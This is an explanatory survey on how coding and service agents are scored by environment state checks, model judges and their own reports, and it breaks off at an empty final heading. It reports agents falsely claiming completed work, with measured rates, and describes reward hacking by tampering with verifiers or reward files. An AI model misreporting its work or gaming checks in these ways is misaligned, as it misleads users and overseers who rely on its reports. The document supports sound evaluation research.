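# Environment State Checks and Model-Reported Outcomes in the Evaluation of Coding Agents

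## What an outcome check looks at

A coding agent is a language model that works on software through tools. Given a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug, it reads files, edits them and runs commands until it stops and returns a message. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for deciding which attempts succeeded. The rule can be based on the files and data that exist when the run ends, another language model's verdict on the record of the run, or the agent's statement that the work is finished. These can disagree, so the meaning of a score depends on which one the benchmark uses.

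### What a run leaves behind

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions and records what happens. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model its instructions and the task. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, usually a shell command. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times. The loop ends when the model sends a final message to the user, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", whether or not that file exists.

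An evaluator can examine three things at the end of a run. The environment state is what exists in the agent's working environment, including files, repository contents, database rows and running services. The action log is the harness's record of tool calls and their outputs. The agent's report is what the agent says it did, usually in its final message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the gap between report and state with a booking agent that ends by saying "Your flight has been booked". In Anthropic's usage, the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

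An agent can report its outcome by writing to the environment as well as in prose. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for email, payments and shopping, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a supervisor database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) treats that field as the agent's claim. The field is part of the environment state, but it is still a claim because the agent wrote it. The same is true of what an agent writes in a file, such as a RESULTS.md stating that every test passed.

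The transcript consists of the action log, the agent's messages and any visible reasoning. According to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), such records can include prompts, model responses, reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs, error codes and timestamps. Some of these items deserve more trust than others, because the harness records which command ran and what came back, while the model writes the messages and reasoning. Codex stores the two kinds as items of different types, so a program can separate them. *Gaming the Judge* (2026), a paper on agents that operate web pages, makes the same separation by representing a run as a sequence of triples (oᵢ, cᵢ, aᵢ), where oᵢ is what the agent observed at step i, cᵢ is its written reasoning and aᵢ is its action. If someone rewrote every cᵢ but left every oᵢ and aᵢ unchanged, a reader of the transcript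 would get a different account of the run, even though it ended in the same state.

The part of the log that the harness records can also mislead. An agent can run a command that prints "42 passed", and the log will then contain a line that looks like a test result. The log accurately records the command and its output, but a reader has to check both to tell whether any tests ran. A single command can also rewrite dozens of files without printing anything, and the log then shows the command but not the changes to the files.

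### One bug fix, scored four ways

In an invented example, a shop's software has a function that adds up a month's sales, and a user complains that the March total leaves out orders from 31 March. The function counts only orders placed before midnight at the start of 31 March. An agent changes "before" to "at or before", runs the existing tests, which pass, and reports: "Fixed. The monthly total now includes the last day, and all tests pass."

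The repair is wrong because orders carry a time of day. The edit adds only orders placed at exactly midnight, so an order from three in the afternoon on 31 March is still left out of the total. The existing tests passed both before and after the edit because they contain no order from the last day of a month.

Someone can take **the agent's own word** by reading its message and marking the task done. This takes almost no effort, but it gives the wrong answer here. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes the general objection that submission and self-assessment both come from the process under evaluation, so accepting the work requires an observed change in the repository, verified from outside that process. Half of the message is true, since the log confirms that the tests passed. If the agent had never run them, saying they passed would be an overclaim, meaning a statement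 that the agent's own action log contradicts, even if the repair had worked.

**A model judge reading the transcript.** A model judge is a language model that decides, from the material it receives, whether the agent did the task. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple version as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing being judged, C is the context supplied with it, such as a grading rubric, and ŷ is the verdict. The judge gets no other evidence about the case. For the sales bug, x is the transcript, which contains the complaint, a one-character edit, a clean test run and a confident closing message. If the agent printed the file that defines an order, the judge can see that orders carry a time and work out that the edit falls short. Otherwise, the transcript lacks that fact and the judge has to guess.

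Evaluators can change what goes into the packet. Advani tests one version without the closing message and another without any of the agent's prose, leaving only the user's requests and the tool outputs. Removing prose cannot supply a missing fact. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) instead gives its judge the full text of the files the agent produced, along with the change itself and the agent's summary. In the sales case, this would still leave out the definition of an order, because the agent never touched that definition.

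**A model judge that can open files and run commands** works in a loop, as You et al. describe it. At each step it runs a check, adds the result to its earlier findings and either continues or gives a verdict. On the sales bug, it might open the order definition, write a short script that inserts an order at three in the afternoon on 31 March, call the function and find that the total does not change. That result is evidence from the environment, and it settles whether the bug is fixed. But the judge might never write that script, and could instead rerun the existing tests and approve the work because they pass.

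A **state check** is a program that inspects the environment state, or runs tests on it, and returns pass or fail without using the agent's account. The task's author writes it in advance. For the sales bug, it might contain the existing tests, a new test that an afternoon order on 31 March counts towards March, and another that an order on 1 April does not. Once the agent stops, the harness copies the new tests into the repository and runs them. Tests like these, which the agent cannot see and which run only after it has finished, are called held-out tests. The afternoon order is missing from the total, so the run fails regardless of what the agent reported.

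Jarmak points out that a test runner can exit with a success code after finding no tests, so the check should confirm that the expected number of tests ran. If the sandbox (the isolated machine where the agent works) fails to start, that is an infrastructure error and should not count as either a pass or a failure by the agent.

Anthropic usually recommends grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designer did not foresee. However, a pass or fail result alone does not explain why a run succeeded or failed. Anthropic's staff also read transcripts, because the transcript of a failed run can show whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a good solution.

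### Setting the claim against the state

An evaluator who keeps both the agent's report and the result of the state check can sort every run with a clear claim into four groups, based on whether the agent reported success or failure and whether the check passed or failed.

| | State check passes | State check fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent claims completion** | True success | False success |
| **Agent says it did not finish** | Unclaimed success | Honest failure |

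The sales run is a false success. If the agent had written that it could not reproduce the problem and left the function alone, the run would be an honest failure. A run is an unclaimed success if, for example, the agent makes the right repair but cannot get the tests to run on its machine and reports that the job is unfinished.

In this table, the row depends on the agent's report and the column on the state check. An ordinary benchmark score uses only the state check, so it counts false successes and honest failures alike as failures. The difference matters to users, because an honest failure prompts another attempt, while a false success may go straight into the product. Telling all four cells apart requires the report and the state check from the same run. A model judge can also attempt it, because it sees the agent's claim directly. If the judge has only the transcript, it must infer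 the column. A judge with tools can check the state itself, but it observes only the parts it tests.

Some runs give no usable claim of success or failure. An agent may hit its time or token limit before it makes any claim. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write code to control robots, counts such runs separately because a forced stop leaves the agent's judgement unobserved. Advani puts runs with ambiguous closing messages in a third class, and excludes certain AppWorld agents that write "success" every time they finish, because a report that never varies gives no information about what the agent believed. These decisions change the denominator of the false success rate, which could be all runs, all failures, or only failures with an explicit claim. The resulting rates can differ widely.

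### When the check is wrong

A state check is software that somebody wrote, and it can be wrong in two ways, although the table treats its result as the truth. In a false pass, the check accepts work that does not do the task. Suppose the sales test had entered the order with a date and no time, and the system had stored it as midnight. The agent's bad repair would pass, and the run would move into the "true success" cell. In a false fail, the check rejects work that does do the task. This would happen if the test called a helper function by a name that the complaint never mentioned, and a correct repair used a different one. In Jarmak's terms, a check is an oracle, a source of correct verdicts, only for the behaviour it observes.

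A sound check is not enough if the task itself is flawed. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, an audit of widely used agent benchmarks, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish outcome validity from task validity. Outcome validity means that a pass indicates success at the task. The midnight order and the unmentioned helper both violate it. Task validity means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. This fails if, for example, the version history of the shop's repository still contains the later commit in which a human programmer fixed the sales bug. An agent that copies that commit leaves behind working code, so the state check correctly passes it, but the score no longer measures debugging. Task validity also fails when the task is impossible, for instance because a package it needs is no longer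 available online, since even a capable agent will then fail.

### The same signals as rewards

Developers also use these scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. For coding agents, the reward often comes directly from a state check. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model after its initial pre-training, uploads the task's tests into the sandbox after the agent has finished, runs them on the final state, and gives a reward of 1.0 if all pass and 0.0 otherwise. It uses no model judge. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* documents a similar arrangement, in which each task is a folder with an instruction, a sandbox and a set of tests, and the test result becomes the reward. The benchmark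 Terminal-Bench 2.0 is distributed through the same framework, so the same task format can be used for evaluation and training.

Other kinds of scoring can also supply rewards. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) studies tests, model judges that use rubrics, user feedback, and judges that inspect a codebase directly. It treats all of these as proxies for what the person wanted. Scoring errors distort a benchmark result, but when the score is a reward they also affect what the model learns, because a false pass reinforces bad work and a false fail penalises good work.

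Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training method, compares several attempts at the same task. If a model makes eight attempts at the sales bug, graded by the faulty check with the midnight order, one might be a correct repair, one the bad "at or before" edit, and six failures. The correct repair and the bad edit each get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the mean is 0.25. The method subtracts the mean from each reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. Before the division, the correct repair and the bad edit are both at +0.75 and the other six are at −0.25, so training pushes the model equally hard towards both edits.

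*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) generalizes this using ρ⁺, the probability that a check passes wrong work, and ρ⁻, the probability that it fails right work. If errors depend only on whether the work is right or wrong, the average reward is 1 − ρ⁻ for right work and ρ⁺ for wrong work, so the gap that training can learn from is 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With ρ⁺ at 0.1 and ρ⁻ at 0.2, the average rewards are 0.8 and 0.1, and the gap is 0.7. The midnight error violates this condition because it passes one particular wrong edit every time. A model can learn to make that edit, whereas it cannot learn to provoke random errors. Reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the intended task, often starts from a regularity like this.

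A reward also has the same gaps as the check it is based on. If it depended only on the agent's report, every claim of completion would be rewarded equally, whatever the code did. A reward based only on the environment's state gives zero both to an agent that admits it is stuck and to one that claims a repair it never made.

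## How benchmarks check repositories, files and databases

State checks differ in how much of the environment they read. Some run tests on a repository, some inspect a few files on a machine, and some compare an entire database with a correct copy. When and where the check runs also matters, because an agent that can modify the checking program, or something the program depends on, can change its own score.

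### Repositories: SWE-bench

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can resolve real issues, which are bug reports and feature requests that users posted on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 popular Python projects. Each task is based on an accepted pull request (a change proposed to a project's maintainers) that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. The researchers split each change into a test patch, which contains the edits to test files, and a reference solution, which contains the remaining edits. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the change, but not the test patch or the reference solution.

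SWE-bench identifies the tests that measure a repair by running each task's tests with only the test patch applied, then again with the reference solution added. A fail-to-pass test fails without the solution and passes with it, so it indicates whether the issue is resolved. A pass-to-pass test passes both times and is used to check that a change hasn't broken existing behavior. SWE-bench excludes any task without a fail-to-pass test. Of the 93,139 pull requests initially collected, 11,407 became candidate tasks and 2,294 remained in the final benchmark.

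In the sales example from the previous section, the held-out test with an afternoon order on 31 March is fail-to-pass. The test that an order on 1 April stays out of the March total is pass-to-pass, because the old code already excluded that order. An agent that removed the end date would pass the afternoon test but fail the April one.

The agent's submission is a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, the harness prepares a container (an isolated environment built from a stored image) for the task, applies the patch to the code, runs the tests and grades the result. If F is the set of fail-to-pass tests, P the set of pass-to-pass tests and s(t) the result of test t after the patch, the pass condition is:

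resolved = 1 if s(t) = pass for every t in F ∪ P, and 0 otherwise.

A test missing from the output counts as a failure, so an agent gains nothing by stopping the tests from running. A patch that does not apply also scores 0. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a partial fix and a fix that breaks something else both count as unsuccessful.

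The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so whether the issue counts as resolved often depends on a single test. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that the pass-to-pass tests come only from the files that the test patch touches. A patch can therefore break another part of the project and still pass.

Only the patch reaches the scoring container, so packages the agent installed or processes it left running on its own machine have no effect. The patch can still change any file in the repository, including settings that the test runner loads. In the 2023 procedure, the harness applied the developers' tests before the model's patch, so a patch could in principle have altered the tests. E2B, a company that provides sandboxes, lists the current steps as applying the agent's patch, running an evaluation script with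 the held-out tests, and passing the printed output to a separate grading program.

### Whole machines: Terminal-Bench and OSWorld

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a task, which need not involve editing a repository. In the original format, described in Terminal-Bench's *Tasks*, the harness waits until the agent stops, then copies the tests into the agent's container and runs them there. A test might run a script that the agent wrote and look for a particular string in its output. In one task, the tests install a client library for cloud storage and use it to check whether the agent created the right bucket.

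These tests can examine running services and installed software, which a patch would not include. However, they run on a machine that the agent has controlled for the whole task. The agent cannot edit the held-out tests, but it could replace a program that they call. By default, the original format ran the tests in the same shell session the agent had used.

Terminal-Bench originally used a parser in its own code to convert printed test output into a pass or a fail. It now runs on the Harbor framework, where the task's test script computes the score. Harbor's *Overview* requires the script to write a number to a reward file inside the environment. If the agent and the tests share a container, that file is in an environment the agent could modify.

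Terminal-Bench 3.0 runs the agent and the checking program, called the verifier, in separate containers. When the agent finishes, the harness downloads its output files, logs them and uploads them to the verifier's container. Terminal-Bench's developers say that this separation prevents many kinds of reward hacking. It also lets them regrade an old run after correcting a test. However, the verifier can examine only what the harness copies, so each task has to express its result as files. These might be source code or a compiled program for a coding task, or a snapshot of the database for a database task.

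*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on desktop work, in which they operate a real computer with a mouse and keyboard. Its 369 tasks run on Ubuntu and involve applications such as a browser, a mail program and a spreadsheet. No single test format suits all of these tasks, so each has its own scoring configuration. Together, the configurations use 134 evaluation functions.

The agent works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a physical host. After the agent stops, the harness may first save an open file or reopen an application so that the result is readable. A "getter" function then extracts evidence, such as a spreadsheet, the browser's cookies or the text in a window, and an evaluator function decides whether it meets the goal. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the getter retrieves the cookie data and the evaluator checks it for Amazon's cookies.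 The harness copies the data to the host and runs the evaluation there, so the agent can change the evidence but normally cannot change the evaluator. An agent that achieves part of the goal can score between 0 and 1.

This approach takes a lot of work. Xie and colleagues spent about two hours per task writing and checking the evaluation. People who had not written the task then attempted it to look for false passes and false fails.

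### Databases: tau-bench, tau2-bench and AppWorld

In tau-bench, the agent is a customer-service representative for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer, played by another language model, and uses tools to look up and change records. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Each one includes a hidden list of the database changes that a correct agent would make. Applying those changes to a fresh copy of the database gives the goal state. When the conversation ends, the harness compares the agent's database with it:

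r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal database, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain all the required information. The agent passes only if both are 1.

In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if its only change to the database is to record the bottle's return with a refund to the right credit card, and if its messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". It can look up any records, because reading leaves the database unchanged.

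The agent cannot open the database directly. It has seven tools that write to the retail database and six that write to the airline one, and some of these reject invalid requests, such as one that uses a payment method the customer does not have. Other rules exist only in a written policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could skip the customer confirmation that the policy requires, issue a correct return and still score 1.

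Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, which measures consistency as the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. The more familiar pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials, the estimate of pass^2 is the number of ways to choose two successful trials divided by the number of ways to choose any two, which is 15/28, or about 54%. The estimate of pass@2 is 27/28, or about 96%. For customer service, pass^2 is more informative because each customer usually gets one attempt.

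*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, adds a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. It models the phone company's records and the customer's phone as separate databases. The agent can enable roaming on an account, but it has to persuade the simulated customer to switch off airplane mode. At the end of a telecom task, assertion functions test particular conditions, such as whether the phone has service, rather than comparing the databases with a complete goal state.

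A tau2-bench task can also require that specific tool calls appear in the log, or that the conversation meets a description such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". Those criteria apply to the transcript rather than the final state. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports that passing in the airline and retail domains depends on a database check and a check that the agent communicated the necessary information.

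AppWorld, introduced earlier as a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps, has a coding agent write and run programs that call the apps' functions. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) reports that it has 750 tasks, nine apps and 457 callable functions. After the run, unit tests check the apps' databases for both the changes that the task requires and changes that should not have happened, so an agent that pays the right friend but also deletes a calendar entry can fail. The agent's programs change the data that the tests check, since that is how it does the task, but the test results do not depend on the status field that Advani treats as the agent's claim.

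### One refund and three agents

A small invented database illustrates the value of checking for unintended changes. A shop has two paid orders, 501 and 502, and a customer asks for a refund on order 501. Three agents attempt the task, and all report that they issued the refund. The first changes nothing in the database. The second marks order 501 as refunded. The third marks order 501 as refunded but also cancels order 502, which is another customer's order.

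| | Before | Goal | Writes nothing | Writes the right row | Writes the right row and damages another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 501 | paid | refunded | paid | refunded | refunded |
| Order 502 | paid | paid | paid | paid | cancelled |
| Check of order 501 only | | | fail | pass | pass |
| Full comparison | | | fail | pass | fail |

The check of order 501 tests only whether every required change is present, while the full comparison also rejects any other change. Both catch an agent that claims to have issued the refund but didn't, but only the full comparison catches the unrequested cancellation.

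Unintended changes are common. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested 12 models on business workflows such as retail and car insurance, and 79,853 of its 121,680 valid runs failed the state check. Of these failures, 25.36% lacked an expected change and 43.30% contained an unintended one. The two groups may overlap, but at least about 18% of the failures had an unintended change and nothing missing, so a check for missing changes alone would have passed them. In 80.88% of the failures, the agent ended the conversation cleanly and called at least one tool that changes the database. A check for only those two things would have counted these runs as complete.

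Comparing all the data in a database before and after a run can still miss harmful changes. For example, an agent could leave every order intact but give a stranger permission to delete them. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) therefore also compares access rights, settings and data-retention rules. The researchers tested their comparison on every database system they used by deliberately introducing damage and confirming that it was detected.

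The comparison also has to read the right database at the right time. Some checks compute the goal state by resetting the database and replaying the reference solution in it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark that did this without restoring the agent's version afterwards. The benchmark's own software was unaffected, but a harness that later rescored the run read the reference solution's result instead of the agent's.

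### Several right answers and changes that do not matter

Most software problems have more than one good solution, so comparing an agent's code with the reference solution line by line would reject many correct repairs. SWE-bench instead tests what the code does. Its tests can still reject a correct repair, like the one in the sales example that failed over an unmentioned helper function. Jimenez and colleagues tried to exclude these cases by removing tasks whose tests produced errors typical of missing names when run on the old code.

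Yao and colleagues wrote each tau-bench task so that only one final database could be correct. The customer's instructions have to specify a payment method, for instance, because two good agents might otherwise refund different cards. To find remaining ambiguities, they ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and examined the tasks with low or zero success rates. Having one correct result makes it simple and objective to check the agent's final database, but it excludes requests that a real customer would be happy to see resolved in several ways.

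Assertion functions, as in tau2-bench's telecom domain, fall between these. They accept any end state that meets the stated conditions, however the agent got there. Barres and colleagues built the tasks from small components, each with functions that create a problem, functions that solve it and assertions about the result. They could then check automatically that each task starts unsolved and that the assertions hold after the full solution. But if the assertions cover only phone service, they will not detect that the agent also moved the customer to a more expensive plan.

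Exact comparison can flag harmless differences as errors. Two agents that issue the same refund a minute apart may leave different timestamps, and a system may give each refund a random identifier. This is manageable in tau-bench because its tools are deterministic, so the same changes to the same database always give the same result. Exact comparison is much harder on a whole machine, where running a program can create logs and temporary files. Terminal-Bench and OSWorld therefore examine selected outputs.

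A check can also list the extra changes it will tolerate. If A is that set, the pass condition becomes E ⊆ O ⊆ E ∪ A, which means that every required change must be present and any other change must be on the list. The check produces false fails if the list is too short and misses real damage if it is too long. The right list depends on the task. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, most tasks give the agent no reason to alter certain marked records, but one task warrants changing some of them, so the scoring counts only changes beyond those.

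### Tasks where nothing should change

In some tasks, the agent should leave the database unchanged because the customer only wants information or requests something the policy forbids. The goal state is then the same as the starting state, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison.

This is one reason tau-bench also checks what the agent tells the customer. If the customer asks how much an exchange would save, the amount has to appear in the agent's messages. The harness compares the messages with a known answer, so it doesn't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. But it only searches for a string, so a misleading sentence that contains the right number could pass. The list of required strings is also optional. When a task has none and its goal state is "no change", the formula gives full marks to an agent that neither helped the customer nor explained the refusal.

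OSWorld has 30 impossible tasks, such as ones that involve a feature the software no longer has. To score on one of these, the agent has to choose a special action, FAIL, that declares the task infeasible. The score depends on this declaration because no end state could distinguish an agent that recognised the problem from one that gave up for another reason. The evaluator can judge the declaration only because the task's author already knows that the task is impossible.

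### When the environment is unreliable

A correct solution can fail because a website is down, a container does not start or a software package has changed. Simulated services avoid most of these failures. The shop in tau-bench is a set of Python functions and a local database, so it has no outages. OSWorld includes tasks about live information, such as the number of citations a paper has. For these, the getter fetches the value at the moment of scoring and compares it with the agent's answer. This keeps the answer key up to date, but a correot answer can still fail if the website is down or the value changes between the agent's visit and the check.

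Containers are meant to keep software fixed but do not always do so. E2B found that the published SWE-bench images now contain versions of some packages that are too new for the old test suites. In certain tasks, a deprecation warning causes a test failure even when the harness applies the reference solution. E2B also found that some tasks run a project's whole test suite in an order that depends on the file system, and that a different order can make a few pass-to-pass tests fail.

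The usual safeguard against a faulty check is to score the reference solution first, since a check that rejects it cannot be trusted to grade other solutions. SWE-bench and Harbor both support this. E2B's initial test also submits an empty patch, which must fail. These two tests catch checks that reject everything or accept everything, but not a check that accepts a particular wrong answer.

Under Jarmak's rule, mentioned earlier, a run whose environment fails during a real evaluation counts as neither a pass nor a failure. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* describes a summary that gives separate counts for likely infrastructure failures and for failures that could be due to either the environment or the patch, but both stay within the totals for unresolved tasks and errors, so an evaluator who wants to exclude them has to do so by hand. The guide also warns that the harness stores results under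 each run's name, so scoring a new patch under an old name returns the old patch's result.

### Versions in use in late 2026

SWE-bench now has several variants. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that human annotators screened for clear descriptions and suitable tests. It was still a standard benchmark in August 2026, when *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) used it alongside a Java benchmark with the same pass condition. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey from November, also covers SWE-bench Multimodal, which adds visual information, and SWE-bench Pro, which has harder and longer tasks.

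The database benchmarks remain in use too. Sierra, which developed tau-bench and tau2-bench, hosts a public leaderboard for tau2-bench, and Advani's 2026 study used its graded runs from models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. For AppWorld, Advani used published runs from older models, including GPT-4o. In October 2026, *When Interfaces Speak* introduced UI-TAU Bench, in which the agent builds a small interface for the user to fill in. The benchmark still requires the final database to match the goal exactly.

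Terminal-Bench has changed the most. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) uses version 2.1, which has 89 tasks, 28 of them revised after a community review. Version 3.0 has a new set of 74 harder tasks. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, corrected 19 and gave agents a flat eight-hour limit so that frontier models rarely run out of time.

Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show what evaluators need to do with old results. A change in the first number means the tasks or their environments have changed, so the agents must be run again. A change in the second means a check has been corrected and the stored outputs must be regraded with it. A change in the third means the old scores remain valid. Scores can differ greatly between major versions. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0.

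## Model judges and agents' claims measured against the final state

After a run finishes, researchers can compare the state check's result with the agent's claim and a model judge's verdict. These comparisons show how often agents claim success on failed work and how often judges mark that work as failed.

### How a model judge is built

The simplest judges classify a transcript on one question. In Advani's study of false success, the question is whether the agent completed the user's task. The judge returns two fields: "completed", which is true or false, and "confidence", a number between 0 and 1. Advani converts these into a suspicion score, which is 1 − confidence if "completed" is true and equals the confidence if it is false. A run marked as completed with confidence 0.9 therefore gets a suspicion score of 0.1. An evaluator can use such scores to rank thousands of runs and send the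 most suspicious ones to a person.

Model judges differ in the evidence they receive. Among older judges for web-browsing agents, the WebVoyager evaluator receives screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the full list of actions. WebJudge receives the full list of actions and a few selected screenshots. It omits the final answer because the agent may have made it up.

Many judges also use a rubric, which splits the task into criteria that are each worth a set number of points. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one such judge, the Universal Verifier. It writes the rubric from the task alone, before it sees the run, because a model that writes and scores criteria in one step tends to fit them to whatever the agent did. Some of the team's early rubrics included requirements that nobody had stated, and some had criteria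 that depended on each other, so the agent lost points several times for one early mistake.

The Universal Verifier then picks out the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. It scores the rubric once from the action history and again with the screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims. A separate pass looks for side effects, such as a warranty the user never asked for. Finally, it gives a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The verifier consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts.

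### Tasks that no program can check

Evaluators do this because many tasks have no state check. An agent that books a table on a live website changes a database that the evaluator cannot read. A program can only partly assess the results of other tasks. In one, the agent must produce images with the word "FUTURE" hidden in them. A program can confirm that the files exist and have the right resolution, but somebody has to look at an image to tell whether the word is there. Even where a check is possible, it can be slow to write, and OSWorld needed two hours per task.

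A company that runs agents for customers can read its own database, but nobody has written down what the database should contain after each conversation. Advani considers a company in this position that wants to find false successes among thousands of conversations.

### Judges that open files

According to You and colleagues, judges that only read text became less reliable as the work they assessed grew more complex, because they reason in a single pass and cannot check their conclusions against the world. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), an early alternative, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues gave the judge tools. They wrote 55 software tasks with 365 requirements, ran three coding agents on them, and had three experts debate each requirement until they agreed on whether the agent had met it.

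For each requirement, the judge maps the project's files and the links between them, locates the relevant file, reads it and gives a verdict. When judging an agent called OpenHands, it agreed with the experts on 90% of requirements, compared with 60% for a judge without these tools. When the researchers added the components one at a time, agreement rose from 65% with the question alone to 76% with the map, 82% with file reading and 90% with the step that locates the right file. A memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one mistake led to others.

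The model judge's full evaluation cost about $31 and took two hours, while the experts spent 86.5 hours. Individual experts were not especially reliable. For one agent, an expert disagreed with the eventual consensus on almost a quarter of the requirements.

High agreement between a judge and human experts can be misleading when most of an agent's work fails, because a judge that rejects nearly everything will still agree with the experts most of the time. The judge without tools reached 84% agreement on the weakest agent, which met only 22% of the requirements. The study also used the experts' opinions as its reference, so it could not detect mistakes that the judge and the experts shared.

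### What agents claimed when the check failed

Advani uses state checks as the reference instead. The larger of the two datasets has 9,876 tau2-bench runs from eight model families, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorts the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" count as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human counts as an honest failure. A message with both kinds of phrase, or neither, is ambiguous. In a sample of 200 runs, a person agreed with 91.5% of these labels.

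| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 616 (36%) | 753 (44%) | 361 (21%) |

The percentages are shares of the failed runs. They group invented work with incomplete work because the rule is based only on the wording of the agent's report. If an agent issues one of two required refunds and truthfully reports that one, the run still counts as a false success.

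The rate of false successes varied widely between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani found that in its false successes, the model tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Telecom had only 15 false successes. The simulated customer in telecom tasks can see whether the phone works, which may discourage false claims. But telecom tasks differ from the others in many ways, and Advani does not treat this difference as the proven cause.

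The second dataset comes from AppWorld, where the agent's claim is a status field rather than a sentence. Of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". The runs used 2024-era models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), so the figure is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. Another 1,042 runs with the same two agent designs ended without any status. If all of them failed and are included, the share falls to 49%.

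### How many claims of success are false

The tau2-bench figures describe failed runs, but a customer who reads "your refund has been processed" does not know whether the run failed and needs to know how often such messages are false. If all 8,146 successful runs ended with a claim of success, then 616 of the 8,762 clear claims (8,146 + 616), or about 7%, were false. Counting every ambiguous failure as a false claim would raise this to about 11%.

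The 36% and the 7% have the same numerator. The first divides the 616 false claims by all failures, and the second divides them by all clear claims, most of which came from successful runs. If f is the share of runs that fail and c is the share of failures in which the agent claims success, then

share of claims that are false = fc / (fc + 1 − f).

With f at 0.175 and c at 0.356, the result is 7%. If half of the runs had failed and the agents had been just as prone to false claims, it would have been 26%. An agent can therefore produce more false messages just because its tasks got harder.

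The formula assumes that agents nearly always claim success when they succeed, and *CodeActionBench* supports this. Its three robot-controlling agents claimed success in 120 of their 126 successful attempts. They also falsely claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. In total, 27 of their 147 success claims (18%) were false.

When tasks are very hard, false claims of success can outnumber true ones. *Terminal-Bench 3.0: Why capable agents fail confidently* (Turing, 2026) reports 3,600 attempts at 45 difficult terminal tasks and attributes 2,980 failures to the agent. The agents claimed success in 84.3% of these failed attempts and 80.6% of the passing ones. That is about 2,510 false claims and at most 500 true ones, so at least 83% of the claims were false. Turing sells training data for agents and contributed the tasks, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

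These agents ran some kind of check on their work in 76.8% of failed attempts and 76.4% of passing ones. In 65.4% of failures, they claimed success after reading their own check as a pass. According to Turing, the usual cause was a misreading of the task that affected both the solution and the check. One agent ran a program 100 times, got identical output each time and reported that the program was deterministic. But the output depended on the order in which the program assigned work to its tasks, and all 100 runs had used the same order.

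A transcript is hard for a model judge to assess when the agent ran real tests and reported the results truthfully but left out a necessary test. The judge has to notice which test is missing.

### Measuring how well judges find false claims

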